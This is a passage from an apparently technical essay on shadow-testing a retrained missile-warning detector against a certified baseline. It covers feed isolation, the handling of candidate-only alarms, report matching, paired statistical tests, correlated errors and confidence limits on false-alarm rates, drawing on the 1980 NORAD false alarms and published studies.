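Engineers have to choose where that line leaves the live system. Suppose a ground station first finds hot spots in the sensor data, then filters out those that look like glare or noise, and passes the rest to the baseline's classifier. The filter is part of the baseline because it limits what the baseline can report.

If the data is split after the filter, the candidate never receives anything the filter removed. This is still the easiest place to split it, because there is less to copy and the format suits a classifier. Suppose 50,000 hot spots appear in a day and the filter keeps 200. If three of the 49,800 rejected hot spots are real launches, neither detector can report them, and the log will record that the two agreed.

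The effect on the miss rate can be large. Let f be the share of dim launches that the filter removes, and let m₁ and m₂ be the shares of the remaining dim launches that the baseline and the candidate miss. If the two make their mistakes independently, then

P(both miss) = f + (1 − f) × m₁ × m₂

With f = 5% and m₁ = m₂ = 2%, both detectors miss the same 5.04% of dim launches, nearly all because of the filter. Retraining could not bring this joint miss rate below 5%. If analysts looked only at the 200 events that passed the filter, they would estimate it at 0.04%.

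The split should therefore come before the baseline discards anything. The satellite may have discarded some data before transmission, and the ground system cannot recover it. An early split requires copying far more data and giving the candidate its own filter. A disagreement could then come from either the filters or the classifiers, so engineers should record which hot spots the baseline's filter removed. They can also use these records to check the split, which is in the wrong place if the candidate never receives a hot spot that the baseline's filter removed.

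The 1980 wiring shows the benefit of an early split. SAC's direct lines from the satellites branched off before NORAD's processing, so a fault at NORAD couldn't corrupt the data they carried. For the radars that tracked intercontinental missiles, SAC received only NORAD's analysis and had nothing to compare it with.

### Building the channel in six steps

No public account describes a shadow channel for missile warning, so this procedure is a proposal that draws on NORAD's experience where possible.

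Engineers first copy the inputs with a passive splitter, which duplicates the signal without requiring the live computers to send anything extra. A faulty feed could itself cause disagreements, so engineers should check it by running a second copy of the baseline on the shadow side. If its outputs differ from those of the live baseline, the feed or the processing is faulty. Such differences can last for years. Bowsher (1985) told Congress in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* that NORAD's computers and those at the other command posts could produce different assessments from the same input. The Air Force had recognized the problem in 1980, and about half of the differences remained in 1985.

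The second step is to preserve timing. Suppose a sensor message arrives 40 seconds late, after the baseline has labeled the event. A shadow computer that waits for late messages and sorts them into order would give the candidate information that the baseline didn't have, and the candidate would look more accurate than it could be in service. To prevent this, a clock at the split should stamp every message on arrival, and the candidate should receive the messages in the order they arrived, with the same gaps between them. Two signs of failure are a growing difference between arrival times on the two sides and a candidate output that depends on a message stamped later than the output.

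Third, engineers freeze the candidate's version and threshold. If they raise the threshold after two false alarms in March, the record from April onward describes a different detector and can't be combined with the earlier months as a single test. Engineers can check for changes by computing a hash for the program, its parameters and its settings. A hash is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes, so one that differs from the approved hash means that someone has altered the candidate. If a serious fault requires a repair, the repaired version needs a new record. The baseline can also change during a run, so the log should include its version. Keeping each old version of the baseline also makes a later fallback easier.

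The fourth step, blocking every return path, needs the most care. The data line should pass through a data diode, hardware that can carry signals in only one direction. One simple design has a light source at the live end of an optical fiber and only a light sensor at the shadow end. A software error or a wrong setting can't reverse the flow through such a device. At the new radar in March 1980, software was apparently the only barrier. Engineers also have to look for less obvious routes, such as a shared database, a maintenance laptop that someone plugs into both sides, or a technician with a phone line to the operations floor.

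The candidate's outputs should also have a format that the warning network would reject. NORAD's line-check messages were dangerous because they differed from a real attack report only in their numbers. Monitors on the live side can look for messages from the shadow system, and a single one means that the isolation has failed. They have to check what the other command posts receive, because NORAD's own screen looked normal on June 3. Engineers can try to force a leak beforehand, but they should use an off-line copy of the warning system. Any test signals injected during the run have to enter on the shadow side of the diode.

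The fifth step is to limit shared computing resources. A candidate that sends nothing back can still delay a warning if it uses up memory or network capacity that the baseline needs. Such capacity has sometimes been scarce; GAO found that NORAD had put off 49 warning requirements because its computers were too small. The candidate should have its own processors, storage and power supply, and a fixed cap on its use of anything it must share. To test the separation, engineers can measure the baseline's processing time and lost messages for a few weeks before they switch the candidate on. If either gets worse afterward, they should switch the candidate off and investigate.

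The sixth step is recording.

| What to record | What analysts can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every input, with its arrival time | Replay an event through either detector |
| Every score, including those below the threshold | See how close the candidate came to an alarm |
| Every alarm and label from both detectors | Find the disagreements |
| The delay between input and output | Identify correct warnings that came too late |
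| The start and end of every outage, on both sides | Tell a silent detector from one that was not running |
| Software versions and thresholds | Confirm which detector produced each output |

The log keeps analysts from mistaking missing data for good performance. If the candidate is down for 36 hours of a 90-day run and nobody notes it, those hours appear free of false alarms. A regular "still running" signal and consecutively numbered records make such gaps visible. NORAD had no comparable records before June 1980. Its spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications failures produced false warning data perhaps two or three times a year, but no one had kept count.

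### When only the candidate reports an attack

Suppose the shadow channel works as intended, and the retrained detector labels an event as an attack on North America while the certified system reports nothing. The organization could keep the retrained detector's report in a sealed log until the run ends, have a separate team review it after a delay, or tell the crew at once.

The best argument for sealing the log is that the report is almost certainly false. Take some invented numbers. The candidate alone reports an attack 12 times a year by mistake. The chance of a real attack in a given year is 1 in 1,000, the baseline would miss 1 attack in 100, and the candidate would catch 90% of those. The expected number of correct reports from the candidate alone is then

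0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.000009 per year

So about one such report in 1.3 million would be true. Even if an attack were ten times as likely and the baseline missed ten times as many attacks, only about one in 13,000 would be true. A sealed log also protects the comparison, because neither the crew nor the developers can react to the candidate's mistakes.

The drawback of sealing the shadow detector's reports is that the organization might ignore a true warning. The radars might still catch the attack, but later. Borning estimates that 1980s radars could detect an intercontinental missile about 15 minutes after launch, whereas satellite data were available within minutes. By that estimate, sealing a report might delay the warning by roughly ten minutes, which is a large share of the time a president would have.

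Delayed review also gives up those minutes, but it makes better use of the log. A team with no role in operations could check each day's candidate reports against other evidence while that evidence is fresh. The best reason to do this is that a disagreement sometimes reveals a fault in the baseline. For example, the team might find that the baseline has started missing a type of missile in foreign test flights, and the organization could fix the fault months before the run ends. The team could also stop a run if the candidate is plainly broken.

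The delay before reviewers can open the log has to be longer than a missile's flight, and an hour would be enough. If a reviewer opened the log ten minutes after the candidate reported an attack, they would have to decide on their own whether to phone the operations floor.

There is also a strong argument for notifying the crew immediately. Missing a nuclear attack would be so disastrous that even a tiny chance of a true warning may deserve a minute of their attention. They could treat the candidate's report only as a reason to look again at the sensor data. Officers in 1979 and 1980 found out within minutes that their displays were wrong. After June 3, the command centers kept a secure telephone line open so that one center could quickly correct a false display at another, according to a fact sheet circulated by Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser. A modern crew could check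 a report from the candidate in a similar way.

But people at SAC acted before they had finished checking. On June 3, the order to start engines came within about two minutes, although the direct sensor data showed no attack. Brown told Carter that SAC took such steps as a precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. A report from the candidate marked "for information only" might well have had the same effect, giving the candidate operational authority in practice.

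Hart and Goldwater thought that SAC's order that day was prudent, and that the people in the system had judged the data correctly and prevented anything irreversible. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) argues that operators gave far too much weight to a display of random numbers, and that it is hard to see why SAC sounded the alarm again on June 6, when everyone knew the system was producing errors. It also suggests that a display produced by a sophisticated AI system could be harder to dismiss, since calling NORAD might not help if NORAD didn't know how the system had reached its result.

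The second reading seems more relevant to a shadow run. In 1980, officers could rule out an attack partly because the numbers were absurd and differed from post to post. A learned classifier would probably make a more plausible mistake, such as reporting one missile on a realistic path. Repeated notices could also reduce trust in the baseline. In the June memorandum, Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real one.

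For a first run, the safest choice is probably to seal the log for at least an hour and then have a separate team review it each day. If leaders don't trust the baseline with some new missile, they have good reason to want the candidate's reports immediately. In that case they should stop calling the arrangement a shadow run, approve the candidate for a limited warning role, and train crews to use it.

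The organization should put whichever rule it chooses in writing before the first data arrive. *3/6 June False Indications* (Budura, 1980) records that after June 1980 SAC adopted a rule not to change its alert posture until NORAD expressed enough confidence in the warning or the sensors supported it directly. By then crews had already started their engines twice. A rule for a shadow run should state who may open the log, how long they must wait and what would make them stop the run. A senior official should sign it and explicitly accept that a true warning could go unread.

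The rule should also cover an international crisis, when the chance of an attack is higher and people will be more tempted to look at the log early. Borning points out that officers would also be less ready to dismiss a false warning then. The organization could switch the candidate off during a crisis or keep the log sealed as usual. If it shows the candidate's reports to the crew, the shadow run ends at that moment, because the crew's decisions are no longer independent of the candidate's outputs.

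## Comparing the two detectors and finding out which was right

After a shadow run, analysts have a log of reports from each detector but no record of what really happened. They first have to work out which reports refer to the same event, and then they need evidence of what that event was.

### Matching reports to events

Two detectors' reports of the same launch rarely match exactly. The candidate may report it eight seconds later than the baseline, place it 15 km further north, or show two missiles where the baseline shows one. A matching rule sets limits on these differences. If two reports fall within the limits, analysts treat them as one event and compare the labels. They count an unmatched report as a disagreement, because the other detector reported nothing for that event.

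Suppose the baseline reports three launches from one missile field, at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, and the candidate reports two, at 5 and 30 seconds. The number of disagreements depends on the rule used to match their reports.

| Matching rule | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| Within 5 seconds, one partner per report | 3 |
| Within 10 seconds, one partner per report | 1 |
| Within 10 seconds, several partners allowed | 0 |
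| The whole salvo counts as one event | 0 |

With the 5-second limit, only the first launch has a match, which leaves two baseline reports and one candidate report unmatched. If a report can have several matches, the candidate's report at 30 seconds matches two launches, and the analysts never learn that the candidate merged them.

*Joint Microseismic Event Detection and Location with a Detection Transformer* (2023) describes a neural network for detecting small earthquakes that also sometimes reports two events as one, or one as two. Its developers pair reports with true events using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the lowest total mismatch. For missile warning, the mismatch could combine the differences in time and position.

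The result of the comparison also depends on the unit being counted. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of a picture with a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle, and neither finds the dog. Both detectors failed if results are counted by picture, but at least one was right on two of the three objects if they are counted by object. Likewise, a warning detector that reports nine of the ten missiles in a salvo has failed if results are counted by salvo, but has a 90% success rate if they are counted by missile.

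The effect of the time limit is hard to predict. *Evaluating Multi-station Phase Picking Algorithm Phase Neural Operator (PhaseNO)* (2025) scored detected earthquakes with limits of 1, 3 and 5 seconds. The choice made little difference in one test region and a more noticeable difference in two others.

Analysts can check whether a rule is too tight by applying it to the live baseline and the second copy of the baseline on the shadow side. If the feed is sound, every report should find its partner. To check whether the rule is too loose, they can shift the candidate's log by several hours and match again, so that nearly all the matches are accidents. With 200 baseline reports a day at random times, a limit of 60 seconds either way would give a shifted report an accidental partner with probability

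1 − e^(−2 × 60 × 200 / 86,400) ≈ 0.24

A limit of 10 seconds would reduce this to about 0.05, and a limit on distance would reduce it further. Analysts should choose the matching rule before they open the logs, and also report the count under a tighter and a looser rule. If the candidate looks better under only one of the three rules, the improvement may come from the rule rather than the detector.

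### Was it an attack, and what was it?

In peacetime, analysts know within the hour, without investigating, that an event was not an attack. This is true of every event in the log, including those on which the detectors agreed.

Finding out what the event was takes more work. Suppose the baseline labels an event "other launch" and the candidate labels it "no launch". Both are right that it was not an attack, but one is wrong about whether there was a launch. The error matters because a detector that mistakes a test flight for glare might make the same mistake with an attacking missile.

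Launch notices are the easiest evidence to use. Governments and space companies announce many launches beforehand so that ships and aircraft can stay clear. A notice can confirm the time and place, but a missing notice proves little because some countries don't announce every test. Radar can confirm that an object flew and show its path, if it rose above the radar's horizon. Later intelligence may identify the type of missile, perhaps after several weeks, and will cover some countries much better than others. The events that adjudicators can settle will therefore tend to be large, announced or closely watched.

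Such evidence is independent only if neither detector used it. If the candidate combines satellite and radar tracks, for example, the same radar tracks can't settle whether it was right. The US FDA similarly advises, in its guidance on evaluating medical tests, that the procedure for deciding whether a patient is ill should not depend on the new test's result. Adjudicators of missile events should also work without seeing the detectors' labels.

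A third detector of the same kind is a poor way to settle disagreements between the first two. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 disagreements between a new test for respiratory infections and an established one. A third test agreed with the new one 55 times and with the established one 31 times. The researchers concluded that this did not establish which result was correct, partly because the third test had its own limitations, and they left the original results unchanged. Another infrared classifier would give equally weak evidence about a disputed launch.

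Some disagreements between the detectors will remain unresolved. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that 34 of the 62 disagreements investigated could not be resolved, five because too little of the sample remained. Dropping such cases would bias the comparison toward easy events. For unclear test results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, once counting them all as positive and once as negative. Missile-warning analysts could do much the same by counting all the unresolved events first in favor of the baseline and then in favor of the candidate. If the same detector leads in both calculations, its lead doesn't depend on the unresolved events.

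### A year of 10,000 harmless events

Suppose a year brings 10,000 events and none is an attack. The detectors' false reports of an attack are distributed as follows.

| Which detector falsely reported an attack | Events |
|---|---|
| Both | 5 |
| Only the baseline | 40 |
| Only the candidate | 15 |
| Neither | 9,940 |

The baseline gave 5 + 40 = 45 false alarms and the candidate gave 5 + 15 = 20. Both totals include the five shared false alarms, so the difference of 25 comes entirely from the 55 disagreements.

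Analysts can use McNemar's test to judge whether chance could explain the difference. If the detectors were equally prone to false alarms, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. In 55 tosses, the expected count for the baseline is 27.5 and the variance is 55/4, or 13.75. The squared deviation divided by the variance is (40 − 27.5)² / 13.75 ≈ 11.4, which is the same as (40 − 15)² / (40 + 15). A common version subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring. This continuity correction allows for the fact that counts move in whole steps while the theoretical curve is smooth:

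χ² = (|40 − 15| − 1)² / (40 + 15) = 576 / 55 ≈ 10.5

The result of 10.5 is well above 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. If the detectors had the same false-alarm rate, a result of 10.5 or higher would occur in about one run in 800. A rough 95% interval for the improvement is 10 to 40 fewer false alarms per 10,000 events. This is good evidence that the candidate gives fewer false alarms, but the test does not measure missed attacks, so a detector that never reported an attack would score even better.

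The chi-squared approximation becomes unreliable when disagreements are few. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* switches to a "mid-p" version below 20 disagreements, which uses the exact coin-toss probabilities but counts only half the probability of the observed result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that this version performs well, whereas the ordinary exact test is too cautious. Even so, very few disagreements provide little evidence. If a year produced only three and all of them favored the candidate, the mid-p value would be 0.125. At least five disagreements, all favoring the same detector, are needed to get below 0.05.

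### When false alarms come in clusters

The coin-toss calculation assumes that the disagreements are independent. False alarms in missile warning often won't be, because one spell of glare on one satellite can produce dozens.

*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma* describes the same problem in a survey. Patients and their relatives each answered several questions, so the answers from one family were related, and the ordinary McNemar test would have understated the uncertainty. The researchers used an adjusted test that treats each family as a group. If all groups are the same size, the formula reduces to

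χ² = (Σ dₖ)² / Σ dₖ²

For missile warning, a group could be a week, and dₖ would be the number of false alarms that only the baseline raised in week k minus the number that only the candidate raised.

Suppose the 10,000 events are spread evenly over 50 weeks, and 31 of the baseline's 40 false alarms came in a single week of glare. The other 24 disagreements, nine from the baseline and 15 from the candidate, each fell in a different week. The weekly differences still add up to 25, but their squares add up to 31² + 9 + 15 = 985. The adjusted statistic is 625 / 985 ≈ 0.6, compared with 11.4 for the unadjusted test without the continuity correction.

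There is now almost no evidence in the candidate's favor. It handled one episode of glare better, but in the rest of the year it gave more false alarms of its own than the baseline did. Analysts should decide how to group events before they see the results, preferably by physical cause, for example by grouping events from the same satellite at the same sun angle. A run that covers several seasons of glare would help more than one that collects more events from a single season.

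### Fifteen new false alarms

Even if the disagreements are independent and the improvement is real, someone should examine each of the candidate's 15 new false alarms, because some false alarms are more dangerous than others. The 40 that disappeared may have been patches of glare that experienced crews dismissed in seconds. The new ones could include one that looks like a single missile on a believable path, which a crew would find much harder to dismiss.

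Reviewers should look for common causes among the 15 events. If nine were submarine test flights, the candidate probably has one specific fault, and navies might well fire more such missiles during a crisis. Reviewers can also replay an event with small changes in brightness or viewing angle. If a tiny change removes the false label, the event was near the threshold. If the label persists, the candidate has probably learned something wrong about that kind of launch.

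In machine learning, a negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as negative flips divided by all cases, which here is 15 / 10,000, or 0.15%. *RAGFlip* (2026) measures negative flips when developers replace part of a search system with an independently trained component. The situation would be similar in missile warning if a different contractor built the candidate.

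Negative flips can be common even when an update is a clear improvement. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates within families of small language models. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. In one set of programming problems, the old models had solved 43 to 125, depending on the update, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those. A certified warning detector should make far fewer errors than these models, so these rates don't apply to it. But the result is good evidence that an update can raise average accuracy and still fail on cases the old version got right.

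Sheng and Lu also tried to predict which cases an update would break. Low confidence in the old model's answers predicted this fairly well on one multiple-choice benchmark, with an AUC between 0.74 and 0.84 for the five updates. On the programming problems just mentioned, the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.64, not far from guessing. No other signal worked best everywhere. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model, but it got some cases wrong that the new one had right. Only one of the three examples they highlight showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. For missile warning, these results are a reason to review all 15 new false alarms rather than only those where a detector had a borderline score.

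According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers retrain a model to add new categories. Teaching a warning detector to recognize hypersonic gliders could therefore make it mislabel older missiles that it used to label correctly.

Developers can try to prevent this during training. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes capping the negative flip rate at zero or a fixed limit. In practice, researchers replace the strict cap with an extra training goal that rewards the new model for imitating the old one. In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (2025), Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues had to improve a Fujitsu classifier of car images without adding errors in one chosen class, and they suppressed the new errors by changing the training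 objective. A warning organization could likewise require that a retrained detector add no errors on submarine-launched missiles.

However, developers can enforce such a limit only on the examples they have, and live data may differ, so a shadow run would be a good way to check whether the limit holds. A candidate that learns to copy the baseline will also copy some of its mistakes, and those won't show up as disagreements.

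### Errors hidden in the agreements

Adjudicating only the disagreements reduces the work, since there are far fewer of them, and finds errors efficiently, since at least one detector must be wrong in each. However, it can make both detectors look much better than they are at identifying the type of event, because it misses the events that both got wrong in the same way. It does no harm when judging whether an event was an attack, because in peacetime the answer is already known for all 10,000 events.

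Medical researchers call this shortcut discrepant analysis and have argued about it since the 1990s. Those who use it compare a new test with an older, imperfect one, run a third test where the two disagree, and assume the results are correct where they agree.

The FDA gives an example with 220 patients. The new test and the old one agree on 211 and disagree on nine. An accurate third test agrees with the new one on eight of those nine. If the evaluators correct only the disagreements, the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 patients with the condition, or 98%. But running the third test on all 220 would show that both tests were wrong on seven patients, six of whom had the condition. The new test actually detects 44 of the 51 patients with the condition, or 86%. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because the corrections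 can only turn disagreements into agreements.

*The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) argues that the estimates are biased upward even with a perfect third test. Other researchers claimed that the bias was usually small for specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, but *Discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 2001) disputes this. *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard* (Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson, 1999) accepts that the resolved figures are biased, but notes that the unresolved ones can be more biased. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, concludes that the method is typically not recommended. Researchers still use it. For example, the meningitis study with 34 unresolved cases also reported that one measure of agreement improved to 95.3% after the disagreements were retested.

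The FDA accepts that checking two tests' disagreements against an accurate third test can show which of the two is right more often. To learn by how much, evaluators also have to check some of the agreements. Hawkins and colleagues give an invented example of 3,000 samples in which evaluators use an accurate test to check 200 from each group.

| Result | Share of all samples | Diseased among the 200 checked | Estimated share diseased, of all samples |
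|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 60% | 190 | 57% |
| Only the new test positive | 20% | 80 | 8% |
| Only the old test positive | 6.7% | 30 | 1% |
| Both tests negative | 13.3% | 30 | 2% |

The last column is each group's share multiplied by the proportion found to be diseased. Diseased samples make up 68% of the total, and those the new test detects make up 65%, so its sensitivity is 65 / 68, or 95.6%. Comparing the new test with the old test alone would have given 90%. The 800 checks give an estimate about as precise as 1,450 checks on samples chosen without this grouping.

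Missile-warning analysts could sample the detectors' agreements in the same way. Suppose the detectors agree on the event type 9,000 times, and adjudicators review a random 300 of these and find no errors. At 95% confidence, up to about 1% of the agreements, or 90, could still be shared errors. That might be more than all the errors among the disagreements. To show with the same confidence that there are fewer than 10 shared errors, the adjudicators would have to review about 2,300 agreements and find none.

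They can use their time better by taking larger random samples from groups where shared mistakes are more likely, such as dim launches, rare missile types and events near the edge of a satellite's view. They then have to weight each group by its size, as in the table.

Some shared errors can be found without outside evidence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gave language models pairs of statements that couldn't both be true, such as "x is greater than y" and "x is less than y". If two models each accept both statements, they share at least one error. A similar check for missile warning would use launches that two satellites detected. If a detector assigns a different missile type to the same launch depending on which satellite's data it uses, at least one label must be wrong. But the check misses mistakes that a detector makes consistently,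 and Gorbett and colleagues found that a model trained to answer such statement pairs consistently rarely contradicts itself even when it is wrong.

### Why the detectors fail together

The baseline and the candidate receive data from the same satellites, so a launch hidden by cloud may be invisible to both. They probably learned from many of the same recordings, and their labels may also come from the same source. If analysts once filed 20 dim launches under "glare", both detectors learned to ignore launches like those. The baseline's past reports may also have supplied some of the candidate's training labels.

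Gorbett and colleagues give a formula for the effect. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors had error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.5% of cases. That figure would rise to 5% if the first detector were wrong in every case where the second was wrong.

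If the two detectors' false alarms were independent, we would expect 10,000 × 0.0045 × 0.002 = 0.09 shared false alarms in the invented year. There were five, about 55 times as many, although the correlation was only about 0.16. Correlation matters just as much for missed launches. Two detectors that each miss 2% of dim launches would both miss 0.04% of them if their misses were independent, but 0.53% if the correlation were 0.25.

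Programs written independently can still fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in the 1980s with a simplified anti-missile system and reported the results in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification to decide from radar data whether an object was a threat and whether to launch an interceptor. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their outputs with those of a trusted version.

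Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases. If failures were independent, the programs' individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such cases, a difference of 100 standard deviations. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. Some students had made the same geometry mistake. When they checked whether three points lay on a straight line, they allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees.

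The experiment used short programs that students wrote for one problem, and Knight and Leveson did not conclude that using several versions is useless. Supporters of the technique criticized the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some of the criticism misdescribed their work.

A recent replication strengthens the main finding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents and tested 48 of the resulting programs on a million cases. At least two programs failed together in 429 cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical error, even when models from different companies had written them in different programming languages. Combining programs still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for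 a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three.

Learned models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on a large set of benchmark questions, when two language models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

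Buying the candidate from a different developer may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of language models from the same family with pairs from different families. By one of their methods, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 to 0.26 when the models came from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. By another method, that share rose slightly. Individual accuracy mattered about as much as correlation, and some of the more diverse pairs included a weaker model.

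These results all concern text or short programs, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation between two infrared detectors' errors. A shadow run can measure that correlation for false alarms, and adjudicated samples can measure it for errors in identifying type. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming independence when the required failure rates are extremely low. A radar would probably provide a more useful second opinion on a missile launch than another classifier trained on the same infrared data.

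## What a record without attacks proves about false alarms

A paired comparison can show that the candidate gives fewer false alarms than the baseline, but approvers also need to know how many it would give in service. The peacetime record can help them estimate this, because every report of an attack in it is false. However, even a record with no false alarms supports a weaker claim than most people would guess.

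### The limit after a run with no false alarms

Suppose the candidate gives false alarms at a constant average rate λ, each independent of the others. Divide a run of length T into n short intervals. The chance of a false alarm in any one interval is about λT/n, so the chance of getting through all of them without one is (1 − λT/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches

P(no false alarms in T) = e^(−λT)

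The 95% upper limit is the rate at which the chance of a clean run has fallen to 5%:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

The first two run lengths in this table come from actual practice.

| Run with no false alarms | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 72 hours | About one a day |
| 80 days | About 14 a year |
| 1 year | 3 a year |
| 30 years | One in 10 years |

A candidate that gave a false alarm every ten days on average would be close to useless, yet it would have a 74% chance of getting through 72 hours without one. Its chance of getting through 80 days would be only about 1 in 3,000, so the longer run would almost certainly expose a detector that bad. The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such runs would pass without a false alarm. It is not the probability that the true rate is below the limit.

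NORAD's spokesmen said its equipment failures produced false reports two or three times a year around 1980. A year without a false report from the candidate could not rule out even that rate.

NASA (2023) uses the same formula for electronic parts, but divides by the number of parts times the hours each one ran. If 231 parts each run for 1,000 hours without a failure, engineers can count 231,000 hours. A warning organization can't shorten its run this way, because 231 copies of the candidate on the same feed would all give the same outputs. A year of running them would still count as one year.

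If the run contains k false alarms, the upper limit is the value of λ that solves

Σ (from i = 0 to k) e^(−λT) (λT)ⁱ / i! = 0.05

The left side is the chance of seeing k or fewer false alarms. The solution is 4.74 / T for one false alarm, 6.30 / T for two and 7.75 / T for three. To show a false-alarm rate below one in ten years, the candidate would need 30 years with no false alarms, 47 years with one or 63 years with two. The candidate in the earlier invented comparison gave 20 false alarms in a year, so its upper limit is about 29 a year.

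### Seasons, outages and crises

These limits hold only if the rate stays constant, the false alarms are independent and the software doesn't change. All three conditions are hard to meet in missile warning.

The Sun is one reason the rate can vary. Some warning satellites orbit above the equator. Around the equinoxes, the Sun lies close to their orbital plane and can appear near the edge of the Earth in a satellite's view. Suppose the glare causes a false alarm every two days for six weeks around each equinox, and the candidate gives no others, for a total of 42 a year. An 80-day run that starts on November 1 ends in January and includes none of this glare, so analysts would report a limit of 14 false alarms a year for a detector that gives three times as many.

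A full year covers both seasons, but only 84 of its days have this kind of glare. If those days pass without a false alarm, the upper limit for the glare season is 3/84 a day, or one false alarm every 28 days. Analysts should report a separate limit for each condition that could plausibly cause false alarms. A year may not be enough to cover them all, since auroras vary in frequency over the Sun's roughly 11-year cycle.

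If the satellite that watches one region is down for 20 of 80 days, analysts have only 60 days of evidence about that region, and the limit on false alarms there rises from 14 to 18 a year. The timing of an outage also matters, because an operator who turns a sensor away from the Sun to protect it removes the hours that would have tested the candidate hardest.

The record's most serious gap is in its coverage of crises, when a false alarm would do the most harm. If a year-long run includes five days of crisis and the candidate gives no false alarms in them, the upper limit on its false-alarm rate in a crisis is 3/5 a day, so analysts could not rule out a false alarm every 40 hours. If they think false alarms come mainly from misread launches, they can get a somewhat tighter limit by counting events instead of days. A clean record over 10,000 events gives an upper limit of 3 false alarms per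 10,000 events, which is 3 in a quiet year with 10,000 events, or one every 11 days in a war with 300 launches a day.

This calculation assumes that wartime launches are no harder to label than peacetime ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in, and that nobody had a way to predict it in one environment from tests in another. In a well-known failure of this kind, engineers reused the Ariane 4 rocket's guidance platform in Ariane 5, wrongly believing that the new rocket would be no more demanding.

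### False alarms that come in runs

A spell of glare breaks the assumption of independence here, as it does in the paired comparison. An error that corrupts a program's internal state can also break it.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a simple model of such runs. Let p be the overall chance of an error on an event and q the chance that one error is followed by another. Then

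P(no errors in n events) = (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − q)p / (1 − p))ⁿ⁻¹

If its errors are independent, a detector that gives a false alarm on 1 event in 1,000 has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 events without one. If each false alarm instead has a 90% chance of being followed by another on the next event, errors come in runs of ten on average. At the same overall error rate, the chance of a clean record then rises to 74%, and analysts would need about 30,000 events to bring it back down to 5%.

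Salako and Zhao apply the model to the safety system of a nuclear plant and conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic". For missile warning, the simplest precaution is to count each run of false alarms as one episode. A year without false alarms then gives an upper limit of three episodes a year. If a typical episode produces 20 false alarms, the limit is 60 false alarms a year.

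### Choosing when to stop

Choosing when a run ends can bias the result. Suppose the candidate averages one false alarm a month. Over a year, some quiet stretches will be long by chance. If the developers report only the longest one and apply the 3/T formula to it, their limit will be below the true rate about 44% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

Extending the run has a milder version of the same effect. Suppose the rules require 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 false alarms a year. A year with no false alarms would meet this, as would 19 months with one or 25 months with two. Each period is fair if the organization commits to it in advance. But if it plans for one year and extends the run after each false alarm, the candidate gets three chances to pass. A detector whose true rate is exactly 3 a year would then pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

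The organization should therefore set the end date before the run starts and count every day of the run. If it wants the option of extending the run, it should set a stricter limit for each check. It can still stop early when the candidate is plainly broken, because stopping then can't lead anyone to approve a bad detector.

### What retraining does to the record

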